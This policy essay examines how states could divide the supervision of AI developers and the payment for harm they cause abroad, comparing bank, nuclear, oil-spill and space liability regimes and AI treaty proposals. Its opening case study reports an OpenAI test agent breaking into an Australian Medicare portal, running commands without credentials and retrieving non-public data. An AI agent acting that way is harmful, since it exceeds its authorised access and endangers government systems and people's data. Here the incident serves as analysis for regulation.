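In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the safeguards it puts on its products, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November.

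Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

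OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after the company reviewed billions of its agents' past runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed it until the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. About 54 days passed before OpenAI had a record of it, 29 more passed before the email to the Australian government, and the last nine passed inside that government. A reporting deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident would have shortened only the 29 days. To shorten the first 54, a law would have to make developers watch their agents more closely, and Australia could shorten the last nine itself.

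The home state here is the United States, which has more AI specialists and more power over developers than any small state. Australia still learned of the breach from the company. Officials in a large home state, like those in a small one, work for their own public, and the incident reports that California requires from developers go to California. The mismatch between home and host states can therefore arise even when the home state is large. The home state's size matters more when someone has to pay for the damage, and the direct damage here was slight.

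### What Australia could do about it

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed OpenAI's breach of a government portal on 23 September. The next day's headline in Combs (2026), *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*, overstated the legal position. By November the Guardian was reporting that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Associated Press reported that it was not clear the breach had broken any Australian law, in The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026).

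Intent is probably the main obstacle to prosecution. To commit Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data, a person must intend to gain access and know it is unauthorised. OpenAI has said the incident was unintentional, but some Australian AI experts called for a prosecution.

*After Social Media, Australia Vows Crackdown On AI Services* (Sen, 2026) reports that since March Australia's internet regulator had been able to fine foreign AI services up to A$49.5 million for letting children reach explicit content. The government could therefore punish OpenAI if ChatGPT showed pornography to a teenager, but it had no obvious way to punish the company for an agent that broke into a government server. Until then its policy, set out in the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, had been to rely on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to test models and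 share information.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Albanese called the company constructive and open, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), and OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry. Australia got this cooperation without any legal power to compel it. OpenAI wants to keep doing business in Australia, and a developer with no business there might not have sent the email.

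The government also ordered a quick review of its own arrangements. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) included whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the review. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

The Australian government plans to create an AI safety regulator and intends to bring a law to parliament in 2027 that would cover every frontier developer that wants to operate in the country. Developers would have to keep their models secure during development and after release, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and let outsiders test their models. The AI Safety Institute would do the testing, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's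 Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not said how large the penalties would be.

The duty to secure models during development is the one that fits the Medicare breach. OpenAI never sold the model involved, so an order to withdraw it from the Australian market would have had no effect. But the law would apply to OpenAI's laboratory only because OpenAI also sells to Australians. A developer that sold nothing in Australia could release an agent onto the same portal without breaking this law.

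The review also suggested a new crime for a company that develops a model that does harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anybody intended the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Prosecutors would still depend on American help to get evidence about what OpenAI's engineers did in California.

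Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to matter. Criminal liability might well deter an executive who visits Australia. If the executive stayed at home, Australia would have to ask the United States for extradition, so this penalty, the toughest on the list, depends most on the home state's consent.

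Two of the recommendations conflict. One would protect developers that report incidents and near misses, in the way Australia already limits how its agencies may use information that hacked companies give them. The other, the new crime, would give developers a reason to consult lawyers before reporting anything. Legislators could reduce the conflict by treating a prompt report as evidence that the developer took reasonable steps, but a developer that admits a serious failure would still be taking a risk.

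### The same tools for AI developers

| Measure | What it protects | What it costs the host state | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding information | time to warn people and repair systems | staff who can understand the answers | the developer has noticed nothing, or leaves things out |
| Requiring a local representative | a way to serve legal papers | little, though small developers may stay away | the representative has no money and no control of the model |
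| Requiring a local subsidiary with capital or insurance | money that local courts can reach | fewer or dearer services, possibly a trade dispute | the harm exceeds the money |
| Restricting access | people at risk from local use | residents and firms lose the service | users get round the block, or the attacker is abroad |
| Freezing assets | victims' claims until a court decides | damaged relations and nervous investors | there is little to freeze |

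The EU already requires foreign developers to appoint a representative there. This costs little and would be worth copying even in a country that required nothing else of developers. Australia's experience suggests also giving every developer the address of a government office that is staffed at night.

Requiring a developer to have a local subsidiary with substantial capital would do the most to ensure that victims are paid, but the host state may have agreed not to require one. The free trade agreement between Australia and the United States, in force since 2005, generally bars each country from requiring the other's companies to set up a local office or company before selling services across the border. The agreement has exceptions, including one for essential security, and Australia would have to argue that one of them applied. Compulsory insurance might give victims some of the same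 protection without requiring a local company.

The bankers' objection to making firms hold money locally also applies to AI, and with more force if many countries do it. Suppose 50 host states each make a developer hold €200 million locally. The developer has then set aside €10 billion, but victims of a €5 billion accident in one country can count on only €200 million of it. The rest is in 49 other countries, whose governments would want to keep it for their own residents. But for small accidents, €200 million held locally may be worth more to a victim than a claim on billions in a foreign court.

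Freezing assets would probably work less well than it did against Landsbanki, because an AI sales company may hold little besides recent subscription payments. If five million local subscribers each pay €20 a month, a freeze might catch one month's payments, or €100 million, after which the developer would probably stop the service. Data centres that the developer owns in the host state would be a better target.

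Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 does not limit freezing orders to banks, and its wording on threats to life and property could cover a foreign developer whose system endangered hospital patients. The developer's lawyers would argue that releasing a model is not an "action" in the Act's sense. After the Icesave affair, a government would also think hard before using an anti-terrorism law against a company from a friendly country.

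### Where blocking stops working

Most of the milder measures get their force from the threat to shut a developer out of the market. That threat is weak when people can use the model without the developer.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with a suitable computer can then run a copy, so a host state cannot cut off access by closing accounts or stopping payments. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways of monitoring and controlling AI systems while people use them, and found that large providers already have the basic technology for fifteen. That finding holds only when the provider cooperates and the user has limited skill. Controls that work through commercial providers stop working when a model runs on the user's own machine, and users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. A host state can ban its own companies from using such a model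 and order local websites to stop offering it, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

Users can also reach a blocked service through a virtual private network, or VPN, which makes a user in Rome appear to be in another country. When ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of professional programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools for getting round the block. The block thus disrupted law-abiding users for a few days, and a criminal would have had stronger reasons to get round it.

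Against an attacker who lives abroad, like the one in the hospital example, blocking does nothing at all.

Some host states have markets too small to matter to a large developer. In a country of 400,000 people where one in ten pays €20 a month, a developer with a turnover of €50 billion earns €9.6 million a year, about 0.02% of its total. If the government demands a subsidiary with €50 million of capital, the developer will find it cheaper to leave. Its system can still harm people in that country afterwards, and the government will have lost the little influence it had.

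A host state can threaten to shut a company out of its market, but the company can also withdraw services to put pressure on the government, even in larger countries. In February 2021 Facebook removed news from its service in Australia for about a week because a planned law would have made it pay publishers. It restored news after the government agreed to amend the law. In Canada, which has about 40 million people, Facebook's owner Meta has blocked news since August 2023 rather than pay under a similar law. News was a small part of what Facebook offered, so these cases do not prove that a developer would give up the whole Australian market.

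A small host state has more control over its own institutions. *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Australia's financial supervisor threatened to act against banks, insurers and pension funds that managed AI risks badly. It had found that some relied too heavily on outside AI suppliers. A country of 400,000 people can do this as well as Australia, which has 27 million. It can also make its hospitals keep their software up to date, keep the records needed to prove a later claim, and avoid depending on a single AI supplier. Services Australia had started repairing the hole in the Medicare portal within four days of OpenAI's email, without needing permission from abroad.

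## Securing compensation before harm occurs

A host state that freezes a developer's assets after an accident catches only the money that is still there. In several other industries, governments settled beforehand who would pay, in what order and up to what amount. For AI, the order would probably be:

1. the developer's own capital;
2. insurance that the law makes the developer buy;
3. a pool that the whole industry finances;
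4. money from one or more states.

Each layer pays only when the ones before it have run out. The developer pays first because it controls the danger and should lose its own money before anyone else does. Most layers have a limit, since insurers don't sell unlimited cover and parliaments seldom vote for unlimited guarantees, so victims bear any losses above the highest limit.

### Bank deposits

When an EU bank fails, the home country's guarantee scheme covers savers at the bank's branches in other member states, but the host country's scheme pays them. Under Article 14 (*Cooperation within the Union*) of the 2014 directive, the home scheme sends the host scheme instructions and money for the payments. The host scheme also handles the savers' correspondence, and the home scheme then reimburses it for its costs.

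This gives savers a local office to deal with, but the home scheme must supply the money "prior to payout", so the host scheme does not have to advance any. If the home fund is empty, savers must wait unless their own government pays first, as the British and Dutch governments did for Icesave savers.

A fund can still be far too small. Since July 2024 each EU deposit guarantee scheme has had to hold 0.8% of the deposits it covers. Suppose a small country's banks have €25 billion of covered deposits, €10 billion of them in one bank with many foreign branches. The fund holds €200 million. If that bank fails, the scheme can normally charge the surviving banks up to 0.5% of their covered deposits a year, or €75 million. The failed bank's estate should repay most of the rest, because EU law now puts covered deposits ahead of other unsecured debts, as Iceland's emergency law did. But estates pay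 out over years, and savers should have their money within seven working days, so somebody has to lend the scheme nearly €10 billion.

The EU's reforms to the directive took effect on 10 May 2026, and member states have until 11 May 2028 to write them into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Deposit protection, use of deposit guarantee schemes funds, cross-border cooperation, and transparency* (2026). The home scheme will be able to pay savers at foreign branches directly if that is cheaper and leaves them no worse off. It will have to tell the host scheme how many savers those branches have and how much they hold. Branches of banks from outside the EU will have to join a local scheme before they take deposits.

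According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2014/49/EU* (2026), banks should bear the cost, and a state may give its scheme only loans or guarantees, for no more than six years and normally as a last resort. The home country's banks are therefore the backstop, and the home state is a possible lender. In the example, the surviving banks could raise about €450 million in six years. If the estate fell short by more than that, the scheme could not fully repay the state's loan. The reform did not create a common European fund, so one large failure could still ruin a small home state that chose to lend.

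### Nuclear power stations

In nuclear law, states do promise public money, but only up to a fixed amount. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without proof of fault. A second treaty adds state funds, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention on Third Party Liability* describes how the two fit together:

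- the operator's insurance or other security pays at least the first €700 million;
- the state where the plant stands pays the next part, up to a total of €1.2 billion;
- all the member states together pay another €300 million.

These amounts have applied since January 2022, and 13 countries belong to the supplementary treaty, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020). The state covers the difference between the operator's amount and €1.2 billion, so a state that requires its operators to insure more than the minimum has less to cover.

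The members divide the final €300 million by a formula that gives GDP a weight of 35% and installed nuclear capacity a weight of 65%. A country with 2% of the members' combined GDP and no reactors would pay 0.7% of the total, or €2.1 million. If it also had a tenth of the members' nuclear capacity, it would pay 7.2%, or €21.6 million. Countries that chose nuclear power therefore pay most of the total, but members without reactors also contribute.

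Slovenia, which has about 2.1 million people and one nuclear power station, belongs to both treaties. The layer of compensation it must fund itself is capped at €500 million, under 1% of its GDP. No accident could ruin it through these treaties, because total compensation under them is limited to €1.5 billion. Compensation for the Fukushima accident of 2011 has passed ¥10 trillion, more than thirty times that limit. Japan belongs to neither treaty. Its government supplied the money through a public body, which the operator and other Japanese nuclear companies are repaying over decades.

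The public money also goes only to victims in countries that have joined the treaty. If an AI treaty copied this rule, a hospital in a country that had not joined would receive none of that money.

### Oil spills

A tanker's flag state, the country that registers the ship, can be tiny, as can an AI developer's home state. The Marshall Islands has about 40,000 people and one of the world's largest shipping registers. If flag states had to pay for oil spills, one bad accident could bankrupt the country. The governments that designed the oil spill compensation regime did not require flag states to pay any of the compensation.

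The shipowner is liable without proof of fault, up to a limit that rises with the size of the ship. According to the IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), the limit is about $6 million for the smallest tankers and $119 million for the largest. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must be insured for this liability, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Member states require a certificate of insurance from every such tanker that enters their ports, including ships from countries outside the treaty.

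An international fund pays for damage above the shipowner's limit until the total reaches about $270 million. An optional supplementary fund, which 34 states have joined, raises the total to nearly $1 billion. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member state. If a small tanker does $100 million of damage, its insurer pays $6 million and the fund pays $94 million, though shipowners have agreed to refund part of the fund's payment.

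The fund collects most of this money after a spill, when it knows roughly what it needs. Its 2024 levies came to £63 million, about four pence for each tonne of oil. Governments do not have to cover companies that fail to pay, unless they have volunteered to. The one exception is the supplementary fund, to which a government must contribute as though its companies had received at least a million tonnes. At 2016 import levels, a state with no oil imports would owe roughly $700,000 for a spill that used up all the compensation available from the supplementary fund.

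In February 2024 an uninsured barge, the Gulfstream, sank off Tobago. Nobody has established who owned it or where it was registered, and the tug involved escaped from arrest in Angola and is still missing. The international oil pollution compensation fund had still paid about US$6.5 million by the end of 2025, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The fund also pays when a saboteur caused the whole spill, although the shipowner then owes nothing. Patients harmed by an attacker who used an AI system would need a fund that likewise pays even when the system's developer cannot be identified or owes nothing.

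The oil funds have paid £823 million since 1978, so they have never faced a loss like the hypothetical €20 billion one. Their payouts are also capped. When the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, the cap was about €172 million and the damage was well over €1 billion. The case was still open at the end of 2025.

The businesses that buy AI services correspond roughly to the receivers of the oil. If they spent €200 billion a year, a 0.3% levy would raise €6 billion in ten years. Most of the money would come from the countries where people use AI, not from the developer's home state. But an AI service, unlike a tanker, does not have to enter a port where an official can ask for its insurance certificate.

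### Satellites

Under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, the launching state owes compensation for any damage on the ground, with no need to prove fault and no upper limit, even if a private company launched the object. Several countries can be launching states at once, because the term covers a state that launches an object, pays another to launch it, or provides the territory or the launch site. The injured state can claim the full amount from any of them.

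The convention has had one real test. In 1978, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris across northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and cleanup, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

New Zealand is in much the same position as a small AI home state. Rocket Lab, a company with its head office in California, launches most of its rockets from New Zealand. Both countries count as launching states, so after an accident the victims' government could claim full compensation from New Zealand alone. New Zealand's 2017 space law therefore allows the minister to require a company to hold insurance and agree to reimburse the government. Unlimited liability has given New Zealand a strong reason to license launches carefully. That liability has been affordable mainly because falling debris has done little damage so far.

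| | Pays first | Backstop | Ceiling | Could it ruin a small state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits in the EU | home scheme's fund | home country's banks, with the home state as possible lender | €100,000 per saver, no overall limit | yes, if one bank dominates |
| Nuclear accidents | operator's insurer | state where the plant stands, then all members | €1.5 billion, or more if national law says so | no |
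| Oil spills | shipowner's insurer | companies that receive oil | about $1 billion | no |
| Space objects | launching state | launching state | none | yes |

### What AI insurers will sell

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. In April 2026 The Information reported that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers asked for such exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, many of which could no longer pay a victim on the developer's behalf. Some specialist insurers do offer explicit AI cover, but rarely more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300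 million of cover in total.

CSIS traces the withdrawal to three problems. Insurers don't know how large or frequent AI losses could be, and they can't see how their customers use the technology. They also fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at the same time. A fire insurer can pay for one burned house because its other customers' houses are still standing, but customers who all rely on the same model could need payment at once.

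A law that immediately required €1 billion of cover would in effect ban small developers, while the largest might insure themselves through companies they own. Legislators could instead start with the amount the market can supply and raise it over time. American reactor operators had to buy about $60 million of cover under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and now have to buy $500 million.

Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, argues that insurers can price rare disasters reasonably well when their own money is at stake. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, which was much closer to the actual rate than the once in 20,000 years estimated by an official American report. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will make AI safer, since an insurer may find it cheaper to pay for good lawyers than for safety.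 Trout accepts that this happened with cyber insurance, and wants the law to settle who is liable and require companies to disclose incidents.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes "shared residual liability", an industry layer of compensation that doesn't depend on commercial insurers. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to the risk it poses, which a regulator would estimate from figures such as computing power and AI revenue. Developers would then have a financial reason to watch each other and to share safety methods. Friedman models the scheme on the American associations through which insurers pay the customers of a failed competitor.

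American nuclear operators have had a similar arrangement since 1975. When damages from an accident exceed the plant's insurance, the owner of every large reactor has to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that such a cap does not limit the harm itself.

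There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so each would carry a much larger share of a compensation pool. An accident could also drive customers away from all of them just when they had to pay into the pool. Computing power and revenue are poor measures of how careful a company is. If contributions depended only on those two figures, a large, cautious developer would pay more than a small, reckless one, and the reckless one would gain nothing by improving. Developers would have to police each other, which would require sharing confidential test results, and competition authorities might object.

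Trout's version gives the job to a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. It would inspect its members and charge them according to risk, without having to show one company's secrets to another. American law already exempts insurers from much of competition law. If the industry doesn't set up a mutual, Trout would have the government make catastrophe cover compulsory and force insurers to provide it jointly.

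A small home state can't build either arrangement alone, because its pool might have only one member. The pool would have to include developers in the United States, and preferably in China too. A large market such as the EU could make membership a condition of selling there. That would bring in most of the important companies without their home states' agreement.

### Should states pay at all?

The case against a state layer is that taxpayers could bear the losses while shareholders keep the gains. Countries might also compete to offer public backing. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, compares how governments organised compensation for vaccine injuries, financial crises and nuclear accidents. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes paid people injured by vaccines regardless of fault, so that manufacturers could deliver quickly. Tran finds wide support among scholars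 for no-fault payments to people harmed by AI, but much less for government financing of those payments. Vaccines protect the public, whereas private companies develop AI mostly for profit. Tran sees a stronger case for public backing where a government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

That exception could cover many small home states, since a government benefits directly if it courted the developer and collects €300 million a year in tax from it. The objection also weakens as the amounts grow. Once the developer, its insurers and the pool have paid all they can, refusing public money no longer punishes any company and leaves the hospitals' patients, rather than taxpayers, to bear the remaining loss.

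Tran also warns that rules like the nuclear ones might exclude poorer countries, which could not afford the required insurance and state funds. Nuclear law had a similar gap. Until the late 1980s its two treaty systems operated separately, so victims in a country that belonged to one were not automatically entitled to compensation for an accident in a country that belonged to the other.

### Sharing the last €8 billion

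Suppose an industry pool pays €6 billion of the €14 billion gap in the invented example, which leaves €8 billion for states.

If the home state has to pay it all, the bill is 27% of its GDP of €30 billion, or €20,000 for each of its 400,000 residents. If all the states involved share by GDP, and the host states' GDP totals €6,000 billion, the home state pays

€8 billion × 30 / 6,030 ≈ €40 million

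That is about €100 per resident. The table adds two rules between these extremes. Under the first, the home state pays the first €3 billion, the 10% of GDP it can afford, and all the states then share the rest by GDP. The second uses the nuclear formula, with computing power in place of nuclear capacity. The table's figure for this rule assumes that the home state's developer has a tenth of the total computing power.

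The last column shows what the home state saves in an average year if better supervision cuts the yearly chance of such an accident by one percentage point, for example from 3% to 2%.

| Rule | Home state's bill | Share of its GDP | Yearly saving from better supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state pays everything | €8 billion | 27% | €80 million |
| Home state pays the first €3 billion, then GDP shares | €3.02 billion | 10% | €30 million |
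| Nuclear formula | €534 million | 1.8% | €5 million |
| GDP shares only | €40 million | 0.1% | €0.4 million |

An authority with 100 specialists might cost €20 million a year. On these figures, a home state that considered only its own costs would fund one only under the first two rules. Sharing by GDP protects the small state from ruin but removes nearly all its financial reason to supervise. Even if the accident happened every year, the state's €40 million share would be far less than the €300 million it receives in tax from the developer.

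Making the home state liable for everything would reduce this moral hazard less than the €80 million figure suggests. A state that can raise only €3 billion will not pay €8 billion, whatever it has signed, and its government knows this. Its incentive to supervise is therefore closer to €30 million, the same as under the rule with a €3 billion limit, and the victims would be €5 billion short. Capping the home state's share and covering the rest from shared funds gives it about as much reason to supervise and pays the hospitals in full.

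Paying most of the bill also gives host states good reason to want strict supervision of the developer, though they would need a treaty to send inspectors there. They also have reason to make their own hospitals repair outdated software, which they might neglect if a foreign government paid for the damage from every attack. A fund could strengthen this incentive by paying less to a hospital that had ignored a known weakness, while still paying its patients in full.

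The developer would have little reason to care who paid the last €8 billion, because it would already be bankrupt. The states could give it a reason to care before an accident by charging an annual fee for their guarantee. A fair fee would be €160 million if the yearly chance of an accident were 2%, and €8 million if it were 0.1%. Nobody knows the real chance, so the developer would argue for the lower figure. The states could respond by offering to cut the fee if private insurers took over part of the guarantee, and see what price the insurers asked.

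## Dividing supervision and payment by treaty

No treaty in force divides the supervision of AI developers between countries, or the cost of the harm they do abroad. Governments negotiating one would have to settle six points:

1. who licenses a developer: its home state on everyone's behalf, each host state for itself, or a common body;
2. who inspects it, and whether host states may take part;
3. which governments must hear of an incident, and how soon;
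4. who may suspend a model, and whether the order applies worldwide or in one market;
5. who pays the victims once the developer's money has run out, and up to what amount;
6. what happens to a home state that neglects its duties.

The EEA's banking rules in 2008 covered much of this list. They did not specify who would pay when a guarantee fund was empty, and the Icesave dispute arose from that omission. The AI texts governments and researchers have written so far leave more points open.

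### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty has not taken effect, because five signatories, including at least three Council members, must ratify it first. In October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and China had not signed.

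Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026, according to a Council of Europe notice (2026). The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so three member states and one other signatory still have to ratify. If all four did so in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies directly to public authorities. For private companies, each state declares whether it will apply the convention's duties to them or take other suitable measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the duties to companies. The EU has declared that it will apply them through its AI Act to companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU. If a developer in Vienna sold a system in Brazil and it harmed people there, the EU's declaration would not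 cover the case.

The convention covers some testing that the AI Act may not. It excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights. The convention might therefore cover an incident like the Medicare breach if it happened in a country bound by the treaty. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

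Article 14 requires states to make "accessible and effective remedies" available for human rights violations, but only as far as their other international obligations already require this. A law that let the hospital patient sue the developer would probably satisfy Article 14, even if the developer were bankrupt. The convention does not oblige a state to pay her, or to compensate another state for its hospitals' losses.

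A group of states could still negotiate a protocol on incident reports or compensation under the convention instead of creating a new organisation. The convention's preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues, and its parties must meet to consider additions. However, a party can leave with about three months' notice, so a protocol on compensation would have to keep a departing state liable for models its developers had already released.

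### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed answer to the home-host mismatch predates the convention. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would set minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. Under one version, a certified country would license developers of very large models, the companies that train them and the data centres that run them.

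Participating states would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to impose these restrictions to be certified itself. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, and each government hopes another will make it. Under this rule, the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid imposing them. Trager and colleagues accept that the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets left.

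This threat would give a small home state a strong reason to supervise its developer, even though almost all the possible victims would be foreigners. If the state lost its certificate, a developer with nearly all its users abroad would lose most of its business. The threat would matter less to the United States, which has a large home market.

The organisation could also send its own inspectors to companies at a home state's request, and the home state would impose any penalties. This would solve the shortage of specialists and make the results more believable. Trager and colleagues recall that Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared his agency's work to lift inspections, which people would trust less if the building's owner did them.

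But the proposal fits a small state with a frontier developer badly. Trager and colleagues expect small states to borrow international inspectors and states with the most advanced companies to supervise those companies themselves. They worry that international inspectors would learn trade secrets and that these would spread to rival countries. Our invented state of 400,000 people belongs to both groups. It needs outside inspectors more than any large country does, but its developer has the secrets that they want to keep from those inspectors.

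Trager and colleagues support their case with examples from aviation and money laundering. Worldwide airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments agreed to create the UN's aviation body, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose enormously. Better aircraft must explain much of the improvement. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which reviews countries' rules against money laundering, found 76% of countries compliant in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This shows that reviews can change laws, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether they reduce money laundering.

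Trager and colleagues want national legislators to create liability rules alongside licensing. They do not propose that a home state should pay when a certified developer cannot, so a victim could go uncompensated even if every government had met its obligations.

Under the proposal, a global summit would start the process and governments would agree on the organisation's structure within six months. Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including China, and the EU signed a declaration about AI risks. Six months later, in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their AI safety institutes in a network. By December 2026 no organisation was certifying countries. Parts of the idea exist separately. The EU sets conditions for selling models there and the United States controls chip exports, but neither judges a country by how well it supervises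 its developers.

### Proposals that need the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban research leading towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agreement relies heavily on verification because the parties would not trust each other.

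The draft aims to prevent harm too large for anyone to compensate. Countries would still need to divide responsibility for smaller accidents, because people would keep using existing AI applications. A small home state would no longer decide how strictly to supervise its developer's largest training runs, because the coalition would set the limits. Scher and colleagues write that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

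Britain has begun looking for that will, with a more modest aim. In September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and said he would put it at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants agreement on four "guardrails":

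- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not cover compensation or distinguish between home and host states. It also sets no time limit for "quick", although a separate British bill on cyber security would require reports of serious attacks on essential services within 24 hours. A deadline in hours would have mattered to Australia, which received OpenAI's email 29 days after the company recorded the Medicare breach. The EU's voluntary code for AI models gives developers two to fifteen days to report, depending on the harm.

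Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so some of these gaps may close. Burnham also offered other governments the institute's expertise, which a small home state could use sooner than inspectors from an organisation that would first have to be created. But the state's developer might hesitate to show an unreleased model to the British government, because Google DeepMind, a competitor, has its headquarters in Britain.

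Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Even after signing such an agreement, Britain would have to pass legislation before it could force a developer to comply.

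Another problem for small home states is that Iceland, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland are not members of the G20. In the 1970s the Basel Committee included Luxembourg alongside the large industrial countries because so many banks had offices there. A small state that is home to a frontier developer could ask for a seat on the same grounds.

| | Council of Europe convention | Trager and colleagues | Manchester Compact announcement |
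|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | no duty to license | home state, under common standards | not covered |
| Inspection | an independent body in each state | home state, or international inspectors at its request | "independent experts", not further defined |
| News of incidents | states exchange information "as appropriate" | the organisation could share information about new risks | developers report quickly, with no deadline |
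| Suspending a model | each state considers banning certain uses | home state can withdraw a licence, others can block imports | people can "step in", with no authority named |
| Payment when the developer cannot pay | not covered | not covered; liability left to national law | not covered |
| A home state that fails in its duties | negotiation | loses its certificate and much of its trade | not covered |

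Tran discusses payment for harm across borders but deliberately does not design an institution, because states are unlikely to agree on binding liability. Negotiators therefore have to write the payment clause largely from scratch, but they can borrow supervision arrangements from finance.

### Joint committees of supervisors

The supervisors of a large international bank often meet in a committee called a college, chaired by the home supervisor. In an EU college, the members share information and plan inspections, and they have four months to agree how much capital the group and its subsidiaries need. If they can't agree, the home supervisor decides for the group and each host supervisor decides for the subsidiary on its territory. A host state with only a branch can get a seat if the branch is important there, for example because it holds more than 2% of the country's deposits.

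An AI treaty could give a seat on a developer's supervisory committee to every state where more than 2% of residents use its models. Dozens of states might qualify, so the committee would need a smaller group to make decisions, as some supervisory colleges for banks have. The rule would also exclude a country where few people use the model but whose hospitals are attacked with it. A better rule would admit any state that has reported a serious incident.

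For a small home state, the committee is the cheapest of the three designs and takes away the least power. The state's officials keep the final decision and can learn from colleagues in countries with far more specialists. But foreign officials would see the weaknesses in its supervision, and its developer might object to sharing secrets with so many governments.

A committee gives host states information before an accident. It would at least have ensured that the Dutch knew about the British supervisor's concerns before Icesave opened in the Netherlands.

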